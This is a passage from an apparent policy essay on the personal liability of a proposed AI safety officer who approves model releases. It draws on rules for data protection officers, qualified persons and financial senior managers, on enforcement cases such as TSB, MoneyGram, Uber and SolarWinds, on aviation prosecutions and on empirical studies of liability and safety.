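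That depends on regulators and courts recognising good work after something terrible has happened. If officers expect to be judged in hindsight, *f* will stay high even for careful people, and so will the number of refusals. Giving the officer a share of the profits from successful releases would also reduce over-caution, but it would create a reason to ignore danger. It may be better to let the board or a regulator reconsider a refusal, as long as whoever reverses it signs for the decision and takes on the duty that goes with it.

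### A veto and a recorded objection

If an officer refuses to sign, the company may look for a second signatory, as a medicine maker can ask another Qualified Person (QP). Lawmakers could make this harder by requiring the company to report every refusal to the regulator, and by requiring any second signatory to read the first officer's reasons and answer them in writing. A second officer who honestly disagreed could still sign, but the regulator would know about the first refusal if a chief executive went looking for someone more willing to sign.

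The law can still protect an officer who has no veto but objects to a decision. The objection has to reach the people who make the decision, give specific reasons, and be stored where the company cannot alter it. It should also count in the officer's favour in any later case. Otherwise *g* remains high, and objecting only creates proof that the officer knew about the danger.

One way to lower *g* is immunity. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal to protect gatekeepers who report their suspicions to a designated regulator from legal actions arising out of the information they provide, as long as they continue to act in good faith. The article argues that the proposal's success would depend on how this immunity interacted with the existing rules on gatekeepers. An officer protected from the regulator but not from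 lawsuits by victims would still have a lot to fear.

Immunity also gives officers a reason to object to everything. If objecting is easy and removes most of the officer's risk, a nervous officer will object to sound releases as well as dangerous ones, and executives will stop reading the objections. Requiring officers to support each objection with evidence and propose a remedy would discourage this. It would also help to require officers who object to keep doing the rest of their job, such as monitoring the model after release.

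### Notice to the regulator on dismissal

A chief executive who cannot override the officer may dismiss him or her instead. The threat of dismissal raises *C*, and an actual dismissal lets the chief executive get around the veto. A duty to tell the regulator about a dismissal, like the one that applies when a medicine maker unexpectedly replaces its QP, can discourage both.

UK financial firms must normally tell the FCA within seven business days when a senior manager leaves the post, and as soon as practicable if they have dismissed the person. This helps the regulator notice a pattern, such as a third head of compliance leaving in two years, but the notice comes after the manager has gone. If an AI safety officer left the day before a planned release, even a prompt notice might come too late.

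An AI law could require notice before an officer's dismissal took effect, and forbid the company from releasing the disputed model until the regulator had spoken to the officer. Dismissing the officer would then not let the company release the model sooner. The company could still dismiss an incompetent officer, but it would have to wait and pay the salary somewhat longer.

The regulator should also hear the officer's side, since a company can describe almost any dismissal as a reorganisation. Under UK company law, a departing auditor of a listed company must give the company a statement of reasons and send a copy to the audit regulator. An AI safety officer with the same duty could not lawfully accept a payment to keep their reasons for leaving from the regulator.

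### Who pays the fine

Large companies normally protect their managers from personal liability by indemnifying them directly or buying directors' and officers' insurance, which pays legal costs, settlements and damages. *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification* (Mullin and Snyder, 2005) cites a 2002 survey in which 98% of American firms with more than 500 shareholders had this insurance. State laws excluded wilful crimes from coverage, but most settlements contained no admission of wrongdoing, so insurance could often pay for them. Some settlements with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, therefore required defendants not to seek reimbursement for their fines.

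Shavell finds that insurance can preserve the incentive to take care if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is and adjusts the premium to match. If the insurer cannot observe this, people take less care. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) finds the same problem when the state makes insurance compulsory. An insurer can easily check whether a factory has sprinklers, but would find it much harder to tell whether an AI safety officer had asked the right questions about a new model. Insurance against fines would therefore probably weaken the officer's resolve.

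A regulator can respond by banning companies from insuring or repaying the fines, as the FCA does. In Shavell's analysis, such a ban tends to make people more careful, but it may also discourage them from useful activities altogether. Capable people might refuse to become AI safety officers unless they had few other prospects.

Mullin and Snyder go further and conclude that a ban is usually inefficient. In their model, the employee gains nothing directly from an offence and commits it only because the company's pay scheme rewards it. The authorities sometimes punish innocent firms by mistake, and a ban then places a heavier burden on honest firms than on criminal ones, because risk-averse employees must bear losses that the firm could bear more easily. They find one good reason for a ban, which is that an employee whose company will pay the fine has no reason to help prosecutors build a case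 against the company in return for a smaller fine.

Mullin and Snyder's conclusion may not carry over to an officer with a veto. They assume that the government can deter offences by setting fines high enough, and they ask how to do so without driving honest firms out of business. That assumption does not fit a release that could cause more harm than the company could pay for, and the officer's refusal may be the last chance to prevent such a release. A ban that affected one or two posts at each frontier developer would also cost honest firms much less than one that covered every manager.

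The company can compensate the officer for the risk without weakening the duty by paying a higher salary. The officer receives the salary whether or not anything goes wrong, so the consequences of signing off improperly stay the same. An indemnity removes those consequences because it pays out only when the officer is sanctioned. Insurance for legal costs is easier to justify than insurance for fines, since an innocent officer may need years of expensive advice to prove that he or she acted properly.

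Insurance could even strengthen an officer's reason to refuse if it paid only after the officer had refused on the record and the company had gone ahead. Suppose again that an override is certain and *g* is 0.5. If a policy covered 80% of the officer's losses after an overridden refusal, but nothing if the officer signed, the left side of the formula would rise from zero to £40,000. The officer would then refuse, as he or she would with strong legal protection for objectors. But because the company would override the refusal, someone else would still have to stop the release to protect the public.

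A law that forbids indemnities also needs to cover informal promises, such as a comfortable consultancy for an executive whom the regulator has banned.

### The data protection officer

European privacy law takes nearly the opposite approach to a personal duty. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), many organisations must appoint a data protection officer (DPO), who advises them on handling personal data and monitors whether they follow the rules. If the organisation breaks the GDPR, the organisation is responsible and the DPO is not personally responsible, according to guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, a former body of EU privacy regulators. DPOs may still face punishment under national law for their own crimes, but the job itself adds little personal risk.

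Article 38 of the GDPR forbids an employer to instruct data protection officers (DPOs) on how to carry out their tasks, or to dismiss or penalise them for performing those tasks. DPOs report directly to the highest level of management. Financier Worldwide's *New DPO guidelines adopted by EU body* explains that even a threat counts as a penalty if it is made because of the DPO's work. The employer may still dismiss a DPO for other legitimate reasons. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

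In the model, this lowers *C* and leaves *S* close to zero. A DPO can object fairly safely, while an officer with a personal duty objects because agreeing is dangerous. The DPO has less reason to be over-cautious or to hide an earlier mistake. But a DPO who prefers to avoid conflict loses little by staying silent. The regulators' guidelines say that DPOs should be able to put a dissenting opinion to the highest management and to the people making the decision, according to Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all*. Even the most determined DPO still has no veto, so those people may ignore the opinion.

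Countries can give DPOs stronger protection than the GDPR does. In Germany, a company that is required to appoint a DPO can generally dismiss that person only for a cause serious enough to justify immediate dismissal. In a case about the chip maker X-FAB Dresden, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) accepted that national law may require just cause even when the dismissal has nothing to do with the DPO's tasks, provided this does not undermine the aims of the GDPR. National law may not, for example, prevent the dismissal of a DPO whose other duties create a conflict of interest. The court found that such a conflict can arise if the DPO also decides why and how the organisation processes personal data. By the same reasoning, an AI safety officer should not also run the product that he or she has to assess.

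In practice, the protection seems to work for many DPOs but not all. Twenty-five privacy regulators collected more than 17,000 responses for a joint report, according to ICS's *EDPB Adopts Report on the Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024) reports that most of the DPOs said they could act independently. The regulators also found that some DPOs had conflicts of interest, too few resources or no reporting line to management. IAPP's *EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance* cautions that the pattern of participation may have skewed the results. DPOs who had lost their independence may also have been reluctant to tell a regulator.

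The EU gives the DPOs of its own institutions more security than the GDPR gives those in companies. They serve terms of three to five years, and an institution may dismiss one early only if they no longer meet the conditions for the job and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) consents. The EDPS's *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025) sets out how it interprets their position, and the EDPS has since adopted a separate decision on dismissals. Requiring consent gives much stronger protection than requiring notice, because the institution cannot remove a troublesome DPO first and explain later. For an AI safety officer with a veto, a similar rule would close one of the easiest ways round a refusal, which is to dismiss the officer, but the regulator would need enough expertise to distinguish an officer who was difficult for good reason from one who was bad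 at the job.

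## Who has been punished, and whether they could have prevented the harm

The closest cases of regulators and courts punishing people in posts similar to an AI safety officer's come from finance, computer security and aviation. In each case, it helps to ask what the person knew, what power they had, whether they made the decision or only checked it, and whether anyone above them faced a sanction.

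These questions also help to decide who was a scapegoat. A person was a scapegoat only if they were punished for the outcome itself, so someone imprisoned for lying about an accident does not qualify. It must also be true that nothing they could have done, with the authority they really had, would probably have prevented the harm. Warning someone more powerful counts as doing something if the warning might have worked. Punishing a manager and sparing the chief executive may be unfair, but it does not show that the manager was powerless.

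### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

Until April 2018, TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. It then moved to a new platform from SABIS, the technology business of its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking began to fail almost immediately, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took until December to resolve. Going back to the old platform was practically impossible. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) explains why it held Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, personally responsible for part of what went wrong.

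Abarca's statement of responsibilities covered the design and management of the whole migration. He also managed the relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had run before joining TSB. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors and considered four of them critical. On 5 April, about two weeks before the migration, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was comfortable with the platform's readiness, although some tests were not yet finished. It had asked the critical subcontractors for their own confirmations only the day before. One had not yet replied, and nearly all the assurances depended on unfinished tasks or tests.

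Abarca did not ask for an update. On 17 April he attested in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The directors had a 972-page memorandum recommending the move, but their papers did not include SABIS's letter.

So he knew that some tests were unfinished when SABIS gave its assurance. He also had power over the programme. He had been instrumental in postponing an earlier migration date, in November 2017, and he chaired the committee that oversaw delivery. Because he both ran the programme and vouched for the supplier, he was a decision-maker as well as a checker. The PRA found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. It set his fine at £116,600, or 15% of his annual income, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

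It is less certain that he could have prevented the failure. The PRA concluded that his failings contributed to it, but the direct causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. A second letter from SABIS might also have been as confident as the first. Still, he could have pressed for evidence of the completed tests, or at least told the board how weak the assurance was. He was not a scapegoat by the strict test. An AI safety officer who signed because a testing team expected its remaining tests to go well would be in much the same position.

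Abarca has a better complaint about being the only individual punished. TSB's risk team had warned the executive committee in January 2018 that an April move would mean departing from several principles meant to limit the risk. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England, but ITPro's *Former TSB CIO fined £81,000 for botched IT migration* reported that Abarca's was the first penalty on an individual. The chief executive, Paul Pester, left in September 2018 without a regulatory penalty.

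### Jes Staley and the letter to the regulator

The FCA punished Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, for misleading it. In 2019 the regulator had asked the bank about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley approved a reply claiming that the two had not been close and had lost touch well before he joined Barclays in December 2015. But Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends in emails, and they were in contact in the days before Barclays announced his appointment, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025).

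According to Fountain Court's *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025), the tribunal found that Staley knew the letter was inaccurate when he approved it. He broke three rules, including the senior manager's duty to disclose what the regulator would reasonably expect to hear. He could have complied simply by correcting the letter. In June 2025 the tribunal upheld his ban from senior management roles but cut his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million, because Barclays had meanwhile decided to withhold deferred shares he might have received. He did not appeal in time. The FCA imposed no penalty on anyone above him.

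This was Staley's second penalty. In 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined him £642,430 after he tried to find out who had written an anonymous whistleblowing letter, but he kept his job.

The founder of a firm can be harder to restrain than a chief executive. The FCA found that Crispin Odey, who founded a London hedge fund company, had removed the committee due to hear a disciplinary case against him. A tribunal has now upheld his lifetime ban (Prickett, 2026, *FCA warns firms to tighten non-financial misconduct compliance*). Like Staley, Odey got into trouble by using power, so we can learn little from either case about what would happen to a safety officer who had too little power.

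### How many investigations end in a penalty

Most FCA investigations into senior managers end with no formal action. Freedom of information requests produced two sets of figures, which together cover most of the regime's history. The earlier set comes from Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Has The FCA Made Individual Responsibility In Banking A Reality?* (2022) and the later from the FCA's *Reference Case Number*.

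| Period | Investigations closed | No formal action | Fine or public censure | Still open at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to March 2022 | 24 | 20 | 2 | 47 |
| January 2022 to late 2024 | 32 | 28 | 2 | 23 |

Of the other two cases in the earlier period, one ended in a ban and one in an undertaking, a formal promise to the regulator. In the later period, the FCA dropped the alleged breaches of the senior managers rules from two investigations while they were still open. The periods overlap by about three months, so the total number of fines and censures could be from two to four. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* gives different figures. It reports 68 investigations since 2017, 35 of them closed, and final notices for only two people. None of these figures would include Abarca, whose fine came from the PRA.

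The FCA has since become somewhat more active. According to Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange*, it opened one investigation into a senior manager in the first ten months of 2024 and seven between November 2024 and July 2025. Three of those seven were into chief executives. The law firm suspects that these people work at smaller firms. In the year to March 2026, the FCA fined 18 individuals a total of £7.0 million and seven firms £122.0 million, according to its *Enforcement data*. The figure for individuals is not specific to senior managers.

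Fines on individuals may also rise. Umesh (2026) reports in *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals* that the FCA proposed changing its penalty rules in June 2026, after tribunals had made it reduce several sanctions, including Staley's.

A low number of penalties could mean that most managers had taken reasonable steps, that the FCA could not prove otherwise, or that it had opened too many weak cases. The figures don't show which explanation is right, but for many managers the investigation itself seems to be the main punishment. Ashurst found that the 101 investigations of all kinds that the FCA closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted 62 months on average. A manager who spends five years under suspicion may find it hard to get another senior job, even if the FCA takes no action. An AI safety officer could reasonably fear that more than a fine.

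### Thomas Haider and the outlets that stayed open

Scapegoating is a greater danger in control functions, because the people in them often depend on others to act. The best-known American case involved Thomas Haider, chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram from 2003 to 2008. Reuters' *Former MoneyGram executive settles closely watched U.S. money laundering case* (2017) reported that compliance staff on Wall Street saw the case as a test of the government's efforts to punish individuals for institutional failures.

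Fraudsters were tricking people into sending them money through MoneyGram, with help from some of its outlets. In April 2007 the company's fraud department recommended terminating some Canadian outlets. It sent Haider and other senior managers spreadsheets on 49 of them, which accounted for about 58% of all reported fraud on transfers to Canada over six months. One man owned or operated four of the outlets, which had produced 150 fraud reports and more than $300,000 in losses. He later pleaded guilty to fraud-related crimes.

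Haider had ultimate authority to terminate outlets over fraud concerns, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*. But the sales department objected, and he left the vast majority of the 49 outlets open. His staff also drafted a general policy for disciplining high-fraud outlets, but sales opposed it and he never introduced it. He organised the compliance programme so that the analysts who reported suspicious activity to the government generally did not see the fraud department's figures.

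MoneyGram agreed to forfeit $100 million in 2012. In December 2014, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider and sought to bar him from the financial industry (FinCEN, 2014). He argued that the law did not allow such penalties against individual employees, but a court disagreed. In May 2017, he settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban on compliance work at money transmitters.

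According to Tehrani (2017), in *Haider Settlement*, Haider gave a different account of his power, saying that he had supported the proposals to terminate and discipline outlets but management had overruled him. He also said that state regulators and an outside consultancy had reviewed the programme without raising the problems in the lawsuit. Tehrani asks what liability managers face if they reject a compliance recommendation. The authorities do not appear to have penalised any of the managers personally in this case.

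Both accounts could be true if Haider had the authority on paper but expected his superiors to reverse any decision that cost too many sales. He accepted the government's version in a settlement, but people sometimes settle because they are tired of fighting. If management overruled him, he was close to a scapegoat for the outlets that stayed open. Being overruled would not explain why the analysts lacked the fraud figures, since he designed the programme and the sales department had no obvious reason to be involved. With those figures, the analysts could have reported the outlets to the government whatever management thought.

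### Joe Sullivan and the hidden breach

Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015. In November 2016 he testified under oath to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating an earlier data breach at the company. Ten days later he learned of a second breach, in which hackers had stolen data on about 57 million users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through a programme intended for researchers who report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Nobody told the FTC, and Sullivan gave a misleading account to the chief executive who arrived in 2017.

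In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Prosecutors did not charge Sullivan with failing to stop the hackers, although many security officers saw the case as a warning that they could go to prison if someone hacked their company. He knew about the breach and the investigation, led the response, and could have made sure that the FTC heard about the breach. His defence was that others at Uber knew about the payment and that disclosure was a matter for its lawyers. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, knew about the payment, and prosecutors never charged him. They gave one of the lawyers immunity in return for testimony, and Uber avoided prosecution by admitting the concealment and cooperating.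 So Sullivan has a fair point about who else deserved punishment, but the case against him was about his own conduct.

### Timothy Brown and the public security statement

In 2020 the software company SolarWinds discovered that hackers, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in its updates. Thousands of customers, including federal agencies, had installed the updates. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown. It was the first time the SEC had sued a chief information security officer, according to Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026).

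The SEC alleged that SolarWinds' published security statement described much better practices than the company had, and that Brown's own internal presentations had documented the gap. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims about the statement continue. The SEC dropped those claims in November 2025, so Brown received no penalty. The SEC had also warned the chief financial officer that it might sue him, but it never did. A Delaware court dismissed a shareholder suit over the directors' oversight. Two board committees had discussed cybersecurity, and the court did not consider their failure to report back to the full board before the attack to be bad faith.

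Because the case never reached trial, nobody established how much money or authority Brown had to fix the weaknesses. But the allegation was narrower, and if the public statement was false and he knew it, he could have tried to have it corrected without a larger security budget.

The case still gives security officers a reason to put less in writing, though that would be the wrong lesson. A good security officer writes down weaknesses and shows them to management, as Brown apparently did, and the SEC used those presentations as evidence against him. An AI safety officer would have a similar problem if the company published a safety report that was more reassuring than its internal test results. An honest internal record would protect the officer only if he or she also objected to the public report.

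### The prosecutions after Linate and Helios 522

Prosecutors usually become involved in aviation cases after people have died. On 8 October 2001, an airliner taking off in fog from Linate airport in Milan hit a business jet that had strayed onto the runway, killing 118 people. The jet's crew had taken the wrong taxiway and reported passing a marking that the ground controller did not recognise. He could not see the aircraft on radar because the airport's old ground radar was out of use and its replacement was not yet working. The airport's signs and markings were also poor.

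In 2004 a court in Milan sentenced the controller and an airport manager to eight years in prison. It gave six and a half years to another airport official and to Sandro Gualano, who had been chief executive of the air traffic control company. On appeal in 2006, judges acquitted the two airport officials and reduced the controller's sentence to three years. They upheld Gualano's conviction, and Italy's highest court confirmed the outcome in 2008.

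The controller could have stopped the jet and asked where it was, but he could not install a radar or repaint a taxiway. Gualano had no part in directing the jet, but he ran the company responsible for the radar. By the end of the appeals, the courts had assigned blame at both the operational and management levels.

Courts in two countries disagreed about whether managers were to blame for the Helios Airways crash. The flight from Cyprus crashed near Athens on 14 August 2005, killing all 121 people on board. An engineer had tested the cabin for leaks before departure and left the pressurisation switch on manual. The pilots missed the setting in their checks, misread the warnings after take-off and passed out from lack of oxygen. Investigators also listed weaknesses in the airline's organisation, quality management and safety culture among the underlying causes.

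Prosecutors in Cyprus charged the company and four of its officials, including the chairman and the chief executive. In December 2011 the judges acquitted them all, finding no causal link between the alleged negligence and the crash. A higher court ordered a retrial a year later, but by then a Greek court had convicted three of the same men, and prosecutors dropped the Cypriot case in 2013.

The Greek court sentenced the chief executive, the operations manager, the former chief pilot and the engineer to ten years each. An appeals court cleared the engineer and upheld the other three convictions, but let those three pay money instead of going to prison. The managers could have improved training and supervision, but it is hard to say whether that would have made this crew notice the switch, and this is presumably why the courts reached different answers. Just culture rules would not have spared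 any of these defendants, because the rules mainly protect people from having occurrence reports used against them.

### Qualified Persons

No public case against a Qualified Person (QP) appears to have enough detail to answer the same questions. National authorities and professional bodies handle much of the discipline of QPs, and many of their decisions get little publicity. A regulator that finds bad batches can also act faster against the factory's licence than against the person who signed. After the valsartan recalls, for example, European authorities stopped the Chinese manufacturer from supplying the active substance to the EU.

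The absence of well-known cases against QPs is weak evidence about how risky the job is. A veto and a written specification may together keep most QPs out of trouble, or their cases may just be hard to find.

### The cases compared

| Person | What they knew | What power they had | Decided or checked | Anyone above sanctioned | Latest outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abarca, TSB | Some of the supplier's tests were unfinished | Ran the migration and had helped to delay it before | Both | No individual | Fine of £81,620 (2023) |
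| Staley, Barclays | The letter was inaccurate | Could have corrected it | Decided | No | Ban upheld, with a fine of £1.1 million (2025) |
| Haider, MoneyGram | Which outlets showed signs of fraud | Authority to terminate outlets, though he said management overruled him | Both | No individual | $250,000 and a three-year ban (2017) |
| Sullivan, Uber | Both the breach and the FTC's investigation | Led the response | Decided | No | Conviction upheld (2025) |
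| Brown, SolarWinds | Allegedly, that the public statement was too favourable | Headed security, but his wider authority never came to trial | Mainly checked | No | SEC dropped the case (2025) |
| Controller, Linate | Not where the jet really was | Could question the crew, but had no radar | Decided | Yes | Sentence cut to three years, confirmed in 2008 |
| Gualano, Linate | Disputed at trial | Ran the air traffic control company | Decided | No | Conviction confirmed (2008) |
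| Three Helios managers | Disputed at trial | Ran the airline or its flight operations | Decided | No | Greek convictions upheld, Cypriot case dropped |
| Engineer, Helios | Not that the pilots would miss the switch | Could have reset the switch | Neither, as he did the maintenance | Yes | Cleared on appeal |

### Judging a decision after the disaster

Nearly all of these people were judged by someone who already knew the outcome. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how much that knowledge matters. They asked people to consider a city that could take a precaution against a river flooding nearby property. The precaution would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million of damage, so the precaution was worth paying for if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

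One group acted as officials at a hearing before any flood and decided whether the city should take the precaution. Another group acted as jurors after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take it. Both groups saw essentially the same evidence about the risk, but 24% of the first group wanted the precaution, while 57% of the second found the city negligent. A third group also judged the case after the flood, but was explicitly warned about hindsight and advised to consider how else events might have turned out. Of these, 56% still found the city negligent.

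So a decision that three-quarters of people would have made beforehand looked negligent to most people afterwards, and telling them to ignore hindsight barely helped. The FCA's guidance on reasonable steps relies on much the same instruction, which is discouraging for the UK regime. The participants were not regulators, who have more time and experience, but Rachlinski and other colleagues later found hindsight bias among American judges too.

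Hindsight matters most when the question is how likely something seemed. An AI safety officer who judged a 1% risk acceptable would be very vulnerable to it, because after a catastrophe few people would believe that 1% had been an honest estimate. It matters much less in the cases of Staley and Sullivan, because a misleading letter or a hidden breach was wrong at the time, whatever happened next. Abarca's case is in between. The PRA relied on documents from before the migration, which showed that tests were unfinished, but those gaps might have seemed minor if the new platform had worked.

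### The nearest human

People can also be wrongly blamed because they were closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The operator may have had little control, for example because they had to take over a confusing problem from the automation at the last moment. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

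In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the software had failed to identify her correctly as she crossed the road, that Uber's safety culture was inadequate, and that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could probably have braked in time, so she was not strictly a scapegoat, but she was the only person charged for a failure that many people had helped to cause.

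The Linate controller and the Helios engineer were also the people nearest to the error. Trial judges sentenced each of them to at least as long as the senior executives. Appeal judges later reduced the controller's sentence and cancelled the engineer's. Appeals can evidently correct this kind of mistake, but only after the person has spent years convicted of killing more than a hundred people.

If a released model caused a disaster through behaviour that nobody fully understood, the AI safety officer's signature would be an obvious place for investigators to start, even though the officer, unlike the driver, would not be the person physically closest to the harm. Asking why someone signed is much easier than tracing a dangerous behaviour through thousands of training decisions. The company would also benefit if the public saw the disaster as one person's error of judgment, because it could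 then replace the officer and keep the same release process.

### Real power and concealed facts

Many of the people punished in the best-known cases did something wrong that they could have avoided. Staley and Sullivan concealed facts from a regulator. Abarca vouched for a supplier without checking enough, and Haider did not pass information about fraud to the people who needed it. Of these four, only Haider has a serious claim to have been a scapegoat, and only for part of what he admitted. In aviation, the people with the strongest such claims had their convictions overturned or their sentences cut.

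Famous cases are a biased sample, however. Prosecutors tend to choose cases they expect to win, which favours those with damning emails or a clear lie. There is almost no public record of compliance officers who quietly lose their jobs after a scandal, or who resign during an investigation that ends without action. There could be many scapegoats among them, and official counts would not include them.

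The cases better support a different complaint, that individual punishment often stops below the most senior executives. No executive above Haider, Sullivan or Brown faced a personal penalty, although at least some of those executives knew about the problem. Courts did convict chief executives in the aviation cases, but only after mass deaths and a criminal trial. An AI safety officer who reports honestly and uses the authority of the post can avoid most of what these people were punished for, but has much less influence over whether investigators also pursue the chief executive who wanted the release.

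## What is known about the effects on conduct and safety

We can learn little about whether the threat of punishment makes people more careful from the few who are punished after a failure, because nobody investigates the accidents that cautious managers prevented. To measure an effect, researchers need to compare people who face personal liability with similar people who do not. Few have done this, and none studied a job that closely resembles an AI safety officer's.

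### Bankers with less to lose

The cleanest comparison comes from nineteenth-century New England, where marriage law affected how much bankers could lose. If a national bank failed, its shareholders, including its directors, could lose their shares and also owe up to the shares' face value. A husband traditionally gained control of much of his wife's property, and his creditors could take it if he could not pay his debts. The states then passed laws protecting the property of women who married afterward. Two bankers in similar posts could therefore have very different amounts at stake, depending on whether they had married before or after the law.

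*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Some managers had less personal liability because they had married after a change in the law. Their banks borrowed more relative to their capital, put off recognising losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married later may have differed in other ways, such as being younger, but the effects were strongest for those whose liability the laws had reduced the most, which youth alone would not explain. The extra risk does not seem to have increased investment in the surrounding counties, so there is no sign that the stricter liability had held back useful lending.

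This is good evidence that people take fewer risks when their own money is at stake. However, these men ran their banks and owned part of them, and they lost money whenever the bank failed, whether or not anyone could prove fault. The result supports personal liability for a chief executive better than for someone who checks the chief executive's decisions. It is also weak evidence of how people respond to a penalty that a regulator seldom imposes.

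More recent American evidence is consistent with this but weaker. In 2001 Nevada limited the personal liability of directors and officers largely to fraud, intentional misconduct and knowing violations of the law. Barzuza and Smith (2014), in *What Happens in Nevada?*, found that companies incorporated there were 30–40% more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct. But companies choose where to incorporate, and those already inclined to misreport may prefer Nevada.

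### Workplace deaths in South Korea

South Korea offers the closest test of whether punishing managers prevents accidents. Its Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect in January 2022 for companies with at least 50 employees and for larger construction projects. If a worker dies and the company's safety system was inadequate, the responsible manager can go to prison or be fined up to 1 billion won (about $700,000).

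Under the Korea Legislation Research Institute's text of the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act*, the person who represents the company and has general control of it can be held liable, as can someone with an equivalent role in charge of safety and health. Construction Law International's *Country Updates* (2024) accordingly lists chief safety officers alongside chief executives among those at risk. Bizhankook reported that companies responded by appointing safety chiefs and enlarging their safety departments. It also reported an employers' federation's count of the first 31 court rulings, which found 29 convictions. Only four of these led to time in prison, while 23 ended in suspended sentences and two in fines.

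Park, Woo and Lee used national accident statistics for 2017 to 2023 to compare changes at companies covered by the Act with those at companies not yet covered. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession. They found no statistically significant nationwide reduction in injuries or deaths, but rates of occupational disease fell significantly in construction (a coefficient of −0.067, with *p* below 0.015). Many occupational diseases take years to develop, so this early fall may reflect changes in claims or diagnosis as much as safer work.

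The Act may have had an effect even though Park and colleagues found no significant one. They had data for only two years after it took effect, and smaller companies knew that it would cover them from January 2024. If those companies were already preparing, the comparison would understate the Act's effect.

The yearly totals are even harder to interpret. Figures in *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) show that deaths from workplace accidents fell from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, before the Act began, with a fall of 18% in 2011 alone. Deaths counted by a different method fell by 7.1%, from 644 in 2022 to 598 in 2023, but Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the government declined to credit the Act. The government was right to be cautious, because if deaths occurred independently and the underlying risk never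 changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about one pair of years in five.

Later reports are no clearer. In January 2026, Financial News (2026) wrote that accidents had hardly decreased since the Act. Kim (2026) reported in *While total workplace deaths hit record low, manufacturing sector fatalities soar 79%* that 113 people died in the first quarter, 24 fewer than a year earlier. *One in Two Fatal Industrial Accident Victims Works in Construction* (Financial News, 2026) reported that deaths in construction were declining by September, but that the government had also stepped up its inspections. A slump in building work would also reduce deaths.

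Theory also gives a reason to expect mixed results. *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) uses game theory to show that punishing managers more heavily does not guarantee fewer accidents, and that the result depends on how much control managers have over workers. A manager who cannot stop workers from taking shortcuts may find it more useful to prepare a legal defence than to try to prevent accidents.

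### A signature on the accounts

In June 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then required similar certifications from listed companies generally. An executive who wilfully makes a false certification can go to prison for up to 20 years.

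Researchers disagree about whether investors valued the signatures. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 42 banking groups and found that their share prices rose when their CEOs certified the accounts, especially if outsiders found those accounts hard to assess. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied a much wider group of companies and found no significant effect. Share prices reflect what investors believed, and investors may have been wrong about whether anyone had become more honest.

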